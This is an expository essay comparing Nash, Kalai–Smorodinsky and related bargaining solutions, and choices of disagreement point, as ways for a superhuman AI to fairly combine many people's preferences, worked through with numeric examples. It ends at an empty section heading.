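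In the original example, this means x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive answer is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so each of them gets 61.8% of their best possible gain. Doubling Ben's scale doubles both his gain and his best possible gain, so the fraction stays the same. After the invention, both would rise from 0.618 to 0.7.

The proof that only this solution fits the axioms for two people starts with a smaller feasible set, which for Ana and Ben is the kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). The kite is symmetric, so the AI must choose (0.618, 0.618) from it. The real feasible set contains the kite and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither person may get less than 0.618. The only point in the real set that gives both of them at least that much is (0.618, 0.618), so the AI must choose it there too.

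Monotonicity protects people only while the ideal point does not change. When project A could use at most two thirds of the resources, Ana's best possible utility was 0.667. Giving Ana and Ben equal fractions of their best then requires 1.5x = √(1 − x), so x = 0.48 and each gets 72% of their best. If engineers remove the limit, Ana's best rises to 1 and the solution moves back to x = 0.618. Ben's utility falls from 0.72 to 0.618 because Ana could now get more. Removing the limit does not change the Nash solution.

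Either rule can make someone worse off when the AI becomes more capable, though in different cases. No rule avoids both problems while keeping the three shared axioms. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that only the Nash solution satisfies those axioms and independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies them and monotonicity.

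Roth traces the equal-fractions rule back to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 for an impartial arbiter to use in settling a dispute. The AI is more like this arbiter than like the negotiators Nash had in mind. But an arbiter still has to explain why a person's best possible outcome should count when nobody will get it.

### How far apart the two solutions can be

For Ana and Ben, the two solutions nearly agree. The points they choose are about 0.06 apart when each person's utility runs from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at their best outcome. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) shows that, on this scale, the distance between the two points can't exceed √5/6, or about 0.37, for any two people.

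The two solutions differ most when the second person can have everything they want while the first still gets half. Beyond that point, the second person loses twice as much as the first gains. The Nash solution gives the first person 0.5 and the second 1, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 0.667. Steinerberger thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores the second person's advantage and the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises it.

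Maximizing the rescaled sum can lead to an outcome about 0.71 away from the one either bargaining solution chooses. Suppose the first person can have a utility of 1 while the second gets 0.01, the second can have 1 while the first gets 0, and the AI can also use lotteries between these outcomes. The totals are 1.01 and 1, so maximizing the sum selects the first outcome, while both bargaining solutions give each person about half. Nozick's utility monster gets everything because it gains far more utility from resources than other people do, but here an advantage of 0.01 is enough, even with everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

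### When more people want what Ben wants

The Nash solution extends easily to any number of people. The axioms stay the same, as Roth explains, and the AI maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose m people share Ben's tastes, and all of them can enjoy project B at once, like a public park. Each has a utility of √(1 − x), so the product is

x × (√(1 − x))ᵐ

which is largest at x = 2/(2 + m). The equal sum is x + m√(1 − x). From m = 2 on, it is largest when Ana's project gets nothing. Equal fractions still require x = √(1 − x), because each new Ben only repeats an equation that was already there.

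| People with Ben's tastes | Ana's share under Nash | Under Kalai–Smorodinsky | Under the equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.618 | 0 |

With eight billion Bens, the Nash solution would leave Ana about one four-billionth of the resources. Her share never reaches zero, because giving her nothing would make the whole product zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still spend 62% of the resources on a project that only she cares about. I doubt many people would call that fair, and it is probably the hardest result to accept for anyone who wants to apply the rule to all of humanity.

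It does depend on project B being something all the Bens can use at once. Suppose instead that its resources are food, which they have to divide among themselves. Each Ben then gets √((1 − x)/m), but his best possible utility is still 1, since he could have all the food. The Kalai–Smorodinsky share for Ana falls to 0.5 with two Bens and 0.30 with eight. The Nash shares are the same as in the table, because dividing the food multiplies the product for every split by the same number. The equal sum gives Ana half of the resources with two Bens and none with four or more.

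Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the symmetry axiom and kept Nash's other axioms. The solutions that remain maximise a product in which one person's gain may have a larger exponent than the other's. He proved that these are exactly the solutions we get by making copies of the two people and applying the ordinary Nash solution. In the Nash column, two Bens against Ana therefore have the same effect as one Ben with twice the bargaining power.

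### Two Bens who negotiate as one

Strangely, this means the two Bens do worse if they form a club and the AI treats it as a single party whose utility is √(1 − x). The product then has only two factors again, so Ana's share rises from 0.5 back to 0.667, and each Ben's utility falls from 0.707 to 0.577.

Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can lose by bargaining as a group, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, found that forming a group doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports their explanation that the members trade several rights to talk for a single one, which helps everyone outside the group.

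Vidal-Puga built a bargaining procedure to test what happens if they keep those rights. Each group first settles on a proposal, and then a random draw decides whose proposal goes forward. In an earlier version, every group had the same chance, but in the new one, a group's chance is proportional to its size. He applied both versions to a three-person example where two people can team up against the third. Bargaining separately, each of the two could expect about 1.135. Teaming up lowered this to 1.125 when every group had the same chance but raised it to 1.167 when chances were proportional to size, so the paradox disappeared.

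*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of rules between these extremes. A group of c people has bargaining power proportional to cᵅ. If α is 0, a group counts as one party whatever its size, and if α is 1, its bargaining power is proportional to its size. Using this bargaining power as the exponent on the Bens' gain gives Ana a share of 2/(2 + cᵅ). With eight Bens, she gets 0.667 at α = 0, 0.41 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 1.

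Groups can also matter because of what they could do without the others. If two Bens could run a small version of project B by themselves, the situation is no longer pure bargaining, and Chae and Heidhues show that forming a group can then be advantageous. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) handles these outside options by keeping the product of individual gains and treating what a coalition could secure as a constraint on the outcome.

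For an AI that serves humanity, it therefore matters who counts as a party. If each country were a party with one factor in the Nash product, a citizen of Iceland would have far more influence than a citizen of India. Treating each person as a party avoids this, and nobody then gains or loses influence by joining a group. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same outcome whether the two Bens who share a park negotiate together or separately, but only because the number of Bens doesn't affect its outcome at all.

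### Equal fractions can leave three people with nothing

With three or more people, the equal-fractions formula can fail badly. Suppose the projects can no longer share resources, so the AI has to choose project A, project B, neither, or a lottery among them. A third person, Cleo, is equally happy with either project. The utilities for Ana, Ben and Cleo, in that order, are (1, 0, 1) under project A, (0, 1, 1) under project B, and (0, 0, 0) if the AI does nothing. Each person's best possible utility is 1, so equal fractions mean equal utilities.

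But whatever lottery the AI runs, Cleo's expected utility is Ana's plus Ben's, so the three can only be equal if all of them are zero. Under the formula, the AI should therefore do nothing, although a coin toss between the projects would give (½, ½, 1) and make all three better off. Roth published this example in 1979. Among billions of people, there will be many like Cleo, whose wishes come true more or less automatically when others get what they want.

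One fix is to let the AI throw utility away. It could toss the coin and then spoil half of Cleo's enjoyment, which gives (½, ½, ½). That is the best outcome with equal fractions, and no other outcome is better for all three. It still fails the ordinary Pareto test, because Cleo loses enjoyment and nobody gains.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, found a better repair. The AI measures each person's gain as a fraction of their best possible gain. It makes the smallest fraction as large as it can, then the next smallest, and so on. Ana and Ben can't both have more than ½, so the AI gives them ½ each and then raises Cleo to 1. The result is (½, ½, 1), with no waste. Like the lowest-rating rule that Hibbard rejected, Imai's rule puts the worst-off first, but it also helps everyone else when it can do so without making anyone below them worse off.

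The repair can't keep everything that made the original solution attractive, because Roth proved that with three or more people, no solution can satisfy the Pareto axiom, symmetry and monotonicity together. Suppose the AI becomes more capable and can now bring about any combination in which nobody has more than 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2. It could, for instance, satisfy Ana and Ben fully and leave Cleo with nothing. The new set contains all the old options, and everyone's best is still 1. Since the new set is symmetric, the Pareto and symmetry axioms require (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Before the change, every outcome on the frontier gave Cleo 1, so she loses a third of her utility because the AI became more capable, which monotonicity was supposed to prevent.

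Imai's solution keeps a weaker form of monotonicity that applies only to some pairs of problems. In this example, the Nash solution chooses the same outcomes as Imai's, (½, ½, 1) before the change and (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) after it. Ana's complaint about Ben's invention is a good argument for Kalai–Smorodinsky when there are two people, but with three, Cleo could make the same complaint about either Imai's solution or Nash's.

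## Is a bargaining solution only a sum with special weights?

In any single problem, a bargaining solution is only a sum with special weights. Once we know what Ana and Ben get under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, we can find weights for which a weighted sum picks the same split. Bargaining solutions and weighted sums differ when the AI could toss a coin between two people, and again after the coin has landed.

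### One over each person's gain

For the Nash solution, each person's weight is one divided by their gain. Ana gains 0.667 and Ben gains 0.577, so her weight is 1.5 and his is 1.732. The weighted sum is then

1.5x + 1.732√(1 − x)

At x = 2/3, each of them adds 1 to the total, so the total is 2. It is 1.998 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 0.618 and 1.991 at the equal sum's split of 0.75.

Nash's proof rescaled the two utilities by these numbers, so that no feasible pair could add up to more than 2. The argument extends to any number of people, as long as the AI can use lotteries. With n people, the Nash outcome has a total of n, because each person's rescaled utility is 1. If another outcome had a higher total, mixing in a tiny chance of it would raise the product above its maximum, because small percentage changes in the factors roughly add up to the percentage change in the product.

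The Kalai–Smorodinsky weights depend on the slope of the frontier instead. Near x = 0.618, Ben loses 0.809 units of utility for each unit Ana gains. A weighted sum is largest there only if the weighted gain and loss cancel out, so Ben's weight must be 1/0.809, or about 1.24, times Ana's. The ratio is 1.15 under Nash and 1 under the equal sum.

Weights like these are useful if several AI systems act separately. Treutlein proves that, at least when the frontiers are smooth, the systems will miss possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum. Suppose two systems each divide one unit of resources between the projects, and each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from both divisions. If one system weights Ana and Ben equally and the other gives Ben 1.5 times Ana's weight, Ana gets 1.19 and Ben gets 1.25. If both systems give Ben 1.25 times Ana's weight, Ana gets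 1.22 and Ben still gets 1.25.

### The weights arrive too late

An AI can't start from the Nash weights, because it needs to know the gains to calculate the weights. Guessing the weights and correcting them may not work either. With equal weights, the AI gets x = 0.75, where Ben's gain is two thirds of Ana's. It then raises Ben's weight to 1.5 times hers, which lowers x to 0.44. The next two corrections take x to 0.91 and then to 0, further from the answer each time. The AI can maximise the product of the gains directly, but then it doesn't need the weights to find the outcome.

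The weights also change when the options do. After Ben's invention, which let half of the resources satisfy him fully, the Nash solution gave Ana 0.583 and Ben 0.875. Ben's weight fell from 1.15 times Ana's to 0.67 times. He wanted everything as much as before, but he gained more, and under Nash a larger gain means a smaller weight. A utilitarian who had fixed the weights in advance would have kept them.

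Where the frontier is straight, the weights don't determine a single outcome. The frontier after the invention is straight from x = 0.5 onwards, and with the new weights the total is the same whether Ana's project gets half of the resources, 58% or all of them. The Nash solution is 58%. An AI that had only the weights would have no reason to prefer that to giving Ana's project everything and leaving Ben with 0.25.

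### One prize and two claimants

If the projects can't share resources, the frontier is a straight line of lotteries. When project A gets everything with probability p, Ana's expected utility is p and Ben's is 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0 if the AI simply gives everything to one project. Equal fractions also require p = ½. An AI that follows either bargaining solution therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to choosing either project outright.

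Peitler (2024) points out in *Rational Bargaining* that no AI that maximises expected utility can have this preference. Let W(A) and W(B) be the values the AI places on the two awards. A fair toss is then worth ½W(A) + ½W(B), which is an average and so can't be larger than both W(A) and W(B). With the Nash weights, which are 2 for each person here, the weighted total is 2 for the toss and 2 for either award, so a utilitarian AI may toss the coin but has no reason to prefer doing so.

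The economist Peter Diamond thought this counted against the utilitarian. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his 1967 example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to one of them or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government cares equally about the two citizens, the expected-utility axioms make it indifferent between these policies, because either way one citizen ends up with the good and the other without it. Yet many people would prefer the toss, since it gives both citizens a fair chance.

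Epstein and Segal also mention a shipwreck in 1841, after which a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, because this would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against "partiality and oppression". The second reason rests on distrust of whoever makes the choice, so it would apply even if lots had no value in themselves.

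Harsanyi was not persuaded. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that policy makers cannot escape the expected-utility axioms. In 1975, he had replied to Diamond that even if chance did make a decision fairer, an official lottery would be superfluous, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

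Epstein and Segal answer that nature's lottery can count, which is a reason not to hold another. They imagine that organ transplants are without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave things as they are, or draw a random person and force the two to swap kidneys. One person ends up ill in either case, so the utilitarian sum is the same. Under Epstein and Segal's approach, the second draw makes things worse, because chance has already determined who is ill.

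That is the more appealing answer, but it depends on when we start counting. If we start before birth, a person born with a serious illness had the same chance of good health as everyone else, so perhaps society owes them nothing further, but if we start after birth, they never had that chance. Epstein and Segal leave the starting date open. An AI that cared about fair chances would have to choose one, and for some people that choice would matter more than any later coin toss.

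### Peitler's case against the coin

Peitler thinks the coin appeals to us partly for reasons we should set aside. People may care about how the decision is made. Ben may mind losing a public toss less than seeing the AI choose Ana, and Ana may feel better about winning if Ben had a chance too. The public toss then makes both better off, so a utilitarian AI can prefer it. To exclude this, Peitler asks us to imagine the arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. A coin is also the obvious way to break a tie, and the expected-utility axioms allow that use. Finally, a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but Peitler is asking what an unbiased arbitrator should do.

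People couldn't easily check whether a superhuman AI was biased, but they could watch a coin toss. Peitler's argument doesn't rule out public tosses.

Tie-breaking applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A rescaled sum gives one person everything even for an advantage of 0.01, so the tie disappears if project A has even a small by-product that Ben enjoys. Someone who thinks Ben should keep a real chance in that case also disagrees with Peitler about secret coins.

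Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence about coin tosses, since arbitrators usually decide whose claim is better, and Diamond's citizens have equally good claims.

To turn his view into a rule, Peitler proposes an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". An outcome that is among the best when the AI can't use lotteries must still be among the best when the AI can. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose the loser always gets 0.25, so the two awards are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). Without lotteries, both have a product of 0.25, so the Nash solution ranks them as tied for best. With lotteries, a fair coin toss gives each person an expected 0.625, for a product of 0.39, so neither award is among the best. Peitler shows that a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for cases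 without lotteries also violates the axiom.

A defender of Nash could reply that an AI can always randomise, so it never has to choose without lotteries. Peitler accepts that the axiom rules nothing out if we consider only problems with lotteries. It constrains the AI only when we compare its choices with and without them, and people who value the coin will say that the AI's choice should change when a fair procedure becomes available.

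Peitler adds a second axiom, under which any lottery between two best outcomes is also among the best. He keeps the Pareto axiom and scale invariance, and weakens symmetry so that it allows ties. He also weakens the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that it applies only if removing options leaves each person's best possible utility unchanged. One rule satisfies all six axioms. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below their disagreement utility, it picks the one with the largest sum of

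(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes this same fraction equal for everyone. The fraction is 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the ideal point.

For two people the proof is short. In the example with two awards, symmetry and the Pareto axiom make both awards best. When lotteries are allowed, both awards remain best and every lottery between them is equally good, all with a total of 1.25. The feasible set from the original example, in which Ana and Ben can share resources, fits inside this larger set and touches the line of lotteries at (0.75, 0.5). Each person's best is 1 in both sets, so removing the extra options can't change which of the remaining points are chosen. Only (0.75, 0.5) was chosen in the larger set and remains in the smaller one, so it is the choice in the original example.

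So Peitler's rule gives Ana's project 75% of the resources, just as the equal sum did. The rule differs from relative utilitarianism in where it places the zero. When relative utilitarianism set the zero at the worst thing the AI could do, the possibility of destroying something Ben treasured raised Ana's share to 94%. If we measure from the disagreement point, that possibility has no effect unless it changes the disagreement point. The rule also answers Treutlein's objection that a rescaled sum can leave someone worse off than no compromise.

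Peitler's rule is much less protective above that floor. If two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, the rule treats every division as equally good, including giving one of them the whole dollar. If eight people share Ben's tastes and can all enjoy project B at once, Ana still gets nothing.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose the AI follows the Nash solution, tosses the coin, and Ana wins. If it applies the Nash solution again, it faces the same two projects and the same product, so it prefers to toss again. It would do the same after every toss, so neither project would ever start.

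Epstein and Segal think the mistake is to treat the choice as if nobody had tossed a coin, because Ben has had his chance and he and Ana no longer have equal claims. They show how serious the mistake can be with an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The plan with the largest product is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects (12 + 2)/2 = 7.

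Now suppose the first person wins the health. If the AI carries out the plan, the utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. If it gives both units of money to the loser, they are 10 and 3, with a product of 30. An AI that bargains again will therefore break its promise. But if both people had known it would do this, each would have expected only (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 before the toss, compared with (12 + 2)/2 = 7 under the plan.

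One remedy is for the AI to keep counting what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, by comparing average utilities over both results of the toss. Keeping the promise gives each person an average of 7, for a product of 49. Breaking it only for the result that occurred gives the winner an average of (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the loser (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5, for a product of 45. The AI therefore keeps its promise, but it has to remember every past lottery.

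It is simpler to bargain once and then maximise the resulting sum. Both people gain 7 under the original plan, so their weights are equal. After the toss, the promised division totals 14 and the alternative totals 13, so the AI keeps its promise without having to remember what might have happened. Maximising the sum also gives it no reason to toss again. But the sum is the same whoever gets the health, so the AI must treat the coin's result as binding.

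A single bargain also helps when there are many separate decisions. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the parties. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work against human extinction. She finds two theories equally likely. One slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours the work against extinction. The other slightly favours giving to homeless people and strongly opposes killing.

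If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a coin for each decision. On a scale where the best outcome for each theory is 10 and the worst is −10, each theory's expected score is then 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, each can concede the decision that has lower stakes for it. Jenny then lets the two people die and funds the work against extinction, and each theory scores 9.

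With fixed weights, an AI could reach that result one decision at a time, as long as neither decision affects what is at stake in the other. It would not reach that result if it rescaled utilities for each decision, because the two theories would then have equal stakes every time. Peitler's rule has this weakness too if the AI applies it separately to each menu. Peitler requires the AI to obey the expected-utility axioms within a problem, but allows its preferences to change from one problem to the next.

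For a superhuman AI, this favours a single bargain covering everything it might do, with the weights fixed afterwards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that nobody can consider every decision at once in practice, so even a very capable AI would have to approximate. Fixed weights also have a drawback, which is that the AI won't give Ben more weight if his life later goes badly in a way the bargain didn't provide for.

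### A geometric average over who you might be

Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil of ignorance took the ordinary average of everyone's utilities. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant starts from the same veil but takes a geometric average over the people the chooser might turn out to be. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their gains. It is 0.62 at the Nash split between Ana and Ben, 0.59 at an even split, and 0 if either gets nothing. Garrabrant keeps the ordinary average for coin tosses and other uncertainty about the world.

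He argues that the product reconciles two ideals. A utilitarian maximises the average utility and an egalitarian maximises the lowest, but both need common units. If the Nash weights set the units, Ana and Ben both have a utility of 1 at the Nash outcome. No other split has a higher average, and every other split leaves one of them below 1, so the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. They don't agree on every outcome that can be rescaled this way. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, multiplying both utilities by 1.618 also sets them to 1, but the utilitarian would still prefer x = 0.75.

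A utilitarian can answer that units should measure how much people care, whereas these units were chosen to make two theories agree. The units changed when Ben's invention changed what was possible, even though his preferences stayed the same. The utilitarian can also ask why a chooser behind the veil who obeys the expected-utility axioms for coin tosses should drop them for the chance of being Ben.

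Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related doubt about the Nash solution. Some donors can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals, and want to divide their money between the two. If each cause benefits in proportion to what it receives, then under the Nash solution, dividing the money equally is exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that many of these donors would be just as happy with the coin toss. They tentatively prefer a form of weighted sum to the bargaining approach.

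Garrabrant accepts that his view breaks the expected-utility axioms, and defends this with the example of a couple choosing where to live. Bob's preference for Boston is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. They agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob does so well if he gets it. Garrabrant thinks they should still go to Atlanta when it does fall through. A utilitarian would object that Bob never got the California job, so it can't make up for what he loses by giving up Boston.

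## What should count as the outcome without agreement?

All of these calculations measured Ana's and Ben's gains from (0, 0), where the AI does nothing. In a wage negotiation, we could check such an assumption. Suppose a worker has another offer at $50,000 and the firm can find an equally good replacement for $60,000. If they fail to agree, the worker takes the other job and the firm hires the replacement. Bargaining theorists usually have this kind of fallback in mind. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, for example, each individual falls back on their own outside option.

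Nobody can opt out of the world a superhuman AI makes. A farmer in Peru who dislikes the outcome will still live in it, and may never hear that there was anything to agree to. People don't negotiate, either. The AI works out what they would have agreed to, and its designers have to stipulate what would happen without agreement. Treutlein runs into the same difficulty with agents who cannot communicate, since it is unclear what it would mean for bargaining to fail when they never bargain.

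### What a good disagreement point needs

A disagreement point assigns each person a utility, so it has to describe a situation definite enough for the AI to compute those utilities. It must also not lie on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing and both bargaining solutions return the disagreement point itself. Finally, it has to stay the same whatever people say or do during the negotiation.

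The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because what each side has without a deal can depend on how they behaved while seeking one. In Critch's example, someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, and the other side might then call the police instead of going home. Nash wrote about this problem in 1953, three years after his original paper, and let the players choose what they would do if talks failed.

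In an example from Treutlein, two players each get 3 if they do what is best for themselves. With that outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each player 4. But one player can commit to an action that, if talks fail, would leave that player with 2 and the other with −3. The Nash solution then gives the threatening player 4.75 and the other 2.5, which is less than the other player would have had without any bargain.

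Treutlein thinks that rational agents should not give in to this kind of coercion and that a threat should not set the disagreement point. To apply that advice, we need to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade, but Treutlein points out that this distinction depends on which outcome we take as the default.

### Predicting what would happen otherwise

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested in 2021 that the disagreement point should be everyone's death. She reasoned that if people fail to build an AI that serves them, they will get one that pursues some other goal and kills them. Every person then receives an outcome at least as good as death. For Ana and Ben, who care only about their projects, the disagreement point is still (0, 0).

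This would give real people a weak guarantee. Kosoy worried that the Nash solution might leave infamous people whom millions of others would like to hurt only slightly better off than dead. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looked safer to Kosoy because it comes close to maximising the smallest gain. Neither solution helps if somebody prefers that everyone die, because that person might block every bargain.

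Kosoy's suggestion also depends on a forecast. Suppose the alternative has a 30% chance of being death and a 70% chance of being ordinary life. Someone who assigns utility 0 to death and 1 to ordinary life then has a disagreement utility of 0.7. If the chance of death is 90%, it is 0.1. People disagree widely about these chances, so the AI would have to use either its own forecast or many conflicting ones.

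If we leave out the chance of death, the disagreement point is a world that continues without this AI. This is appealing because nobody could complain that the AI had made their life worse, but it would be a very low floor if the AI made the world much richer.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) includes a model that illustrates how small a share of resources people could receive if a bargain is measured from the world before AI. The model's bargain is between humanity and a population of AI systems, not among people, but it uses a similar baseline. If humans have a share x of all resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1. If AI raises s to 10, humans are exactly as well off as before with a tenth of the resources, so a bargain could give them only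 slightly more than a tenth and still count as an improvement. Mohseni does not claim that this baseline is the right standard, and notes that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently.

Mohseni also separates this baseline from the disagreement point, which can be lower. In the model, humans have a payoff of about 0.63 before AI. If they would lose half of that when bargaining breaks down, their disagreement payoff is about 0.32. An agreement that gives them 0.4 is then better than no agreement, but it leaves them worse off than if they had never met the AI.

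For many people, the most likely alternative to sharing an AI is using a separate one. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers states, companies or individuals who might build an AI together. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may obtain separate machines that compete. This is the candidate most like a wage negotiation, because these parties could actually walk away. According to the paper, they are more likely to do so if the bargaining is difficult or complicated.

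However, only a few governments and companies could launch an AI of their own. Without an agreement, a nurse in Lagos would live in whatever world their rivalry produced. If we use that world as the baseline for measuring her gains, we have to predict who would win the race, and the AI would then give more to those who had been ahead.

The rivals might also make deals that exclude everyone else. A common prediction is that people without an agreement will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does what is best for themselves given what the others do. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 in the equilibrium. A deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, but the first two can make a separate deal that gives them 8 each and leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so if the third insists on at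 least 15, the other two do better on their own.

Treutlein suggests assuming that, if not everyone agrees to a deal, the others form whatever groups they like and serve their own members, but make no threats. The third player's disagreement utility then drops from 15 to 5. This forecast is probably more realistic, but it also means that people whom a powerful group could ignore without losing much start from a worse position, even if the group never ignores them.

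### Worst cases and empty worlds

Using each person's maximin payoff from game theory as the outcome without agreement avoids the need for forecasts. This payoff is the most a person can guarantee themselves whatever everyone else does. A bargain that gives everyone at least this much leaves nobody worse off than they could have secured alone. Maximin payoffs are usually low, so they tend to leave a lot of room for gain.

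For one person among eight billion, though, the maximin payoff is what that person gets when everyone else tries to make their life terrible. Kosoy thought this was a horrible place to start. Each person's payoff also comes from a different imaginary world, such as one where everybody turns against Ana or one where everybody turns against Ben. And to calculate a maximin payoff, we need a list of what each person could do. The rules of a game supply that list, but people who only have preferences about what an AI should do aren't playing a game with rules.

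The outcome without agreement could also be a world in which no humans exist, which would be the same for everyone and would involve no enemies. Kosoy considered this too but rejected it because, if even one person preferred the empty world, there would be no Pareto improvement over it. Kosoy instead builds the disagreement point from worlds in which one person at a time is missing. Using the empty world would also require everyone to compare their life with never having lived. Ana can do this easily because she cares only about project A, but many people have probably never formed a preference between the two.

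### A coin toss or an equal share

Designers could instead start from a procedure that treats everyone alike. Under a random dictatorship, the AI picks one person at random and does whatever that person likes best. This procedure requires only the utility functions that the AI already has, not a forecast of how history would go.

For Ana and Ben, one project gets everything and each has an even chance, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5). This leaves room for gain because Ben dislikes risk. The Nash solution now maximises

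(x − 0.5) × (√(1 − x) − 0.5)

which is largest at x = 0.631. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, we need the best each of them could get without pushing the other below 0.5. Ana could get 0.75 and Ben 0.707, so their largest possible gains are 0.25 and 0.207. Equal fractions then require

(x − 0.5) / 0.25 = (√(1 − x) − 0.5) / 0.207

and the answer is x = 0.630, where each of them receives 52% of their largest possible gain.

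| Without agreement | Ana's and Ben's utilities | Ana's share under Nash | Under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project gets anything | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| A random dictator decides | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.631 | 0.630 |
| Each project gets half | (0.5, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two solutions were 0.05 apart and now almost coincide. Both must now lie on the part of the frontier between x = 0.5 and x = 0.75, which is nearly straight. If it were perfectly straight, both would be at its midpoint. In this example, the choice of disagreement point matters more than the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

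If each project gets half of the resources without an agreement, Ana has 0.5 and Ben has 0.707. That point is on the frontier, so any change that helps one of them hurts the other. They have nothing left to bargain over, so whoever chose the disagreement point also chose the outcome.

Equal shares leave more to bargain over when people's plans interfere with each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example in which the parties are moral theories. Jane wants to give away her savings and thinks two theories equally likely to be right, one that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If half her money goes to each theory's cause, the two donations cancel out, and the result is worth 0 according to both theories. If all the money goes to bed nets against malaria, the result is worth 3 according to both. If the equal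 split is the outcome without agreement, the Nash solution gives everything to bed nets.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this starting point by comparing it to a market, where people arrive with their own property and trade only if both sides benefit. Each theory owns a share of Jane's money in proportion to her confidence in it. But a critic can reply that the comparison assumes how much each party should control, which is what we wanted the theory to determine. The designers of an AI serving humanity would have to assume that everyone starts with an equal claim to whatever the AI controls.

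Many decisions, such as whether to allow a risky technology, don't involve anything an AI could divide. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket, so the outcome without agreement is again the random dictator's choice. In one of their examples, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts a canary as much as a giraffe, and the other counts it a quarter as much. If a giraffe counts as 1, a coin toss between the theories' favourite shafts has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both theories agree to it.

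The lottery helps less if there is no compromise to find. Suppose someone has 10% confidence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% confidence in a theory that forbids it. The lottery is already on the frontier, so the bargain leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. The three authors disagree about this result. One finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also consider a version that takes the more likely option. If we applied that version to people, the largest group would get its way whenever it had nothing to gain from a deal.

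Random dictatorship is also undefined when the dictator has more than one top choice, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note when they list it as a candidate for moral theories. Cleo, for example, was equally happy with project A and project B, which couldn't share resources. Suppose she is the dictator a third of the time, and the AI breaks her tie in favour of project A. Ana then expects ⅔, Ben expects ⅓, and Cleo always gets 1. That point is also on the frontier, so Ana's chance is twice as large as Ben's only because of the tie-breaking rule.

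Each person has a one in eight billion chance of being the dictator, so almost all of their disagreement utility depends on what strangers would do with unlimited power. Someone whom most people like would start bargaining from a high utility, and a member of a hated minority would start from a very low one.

### Choosing the point by its results

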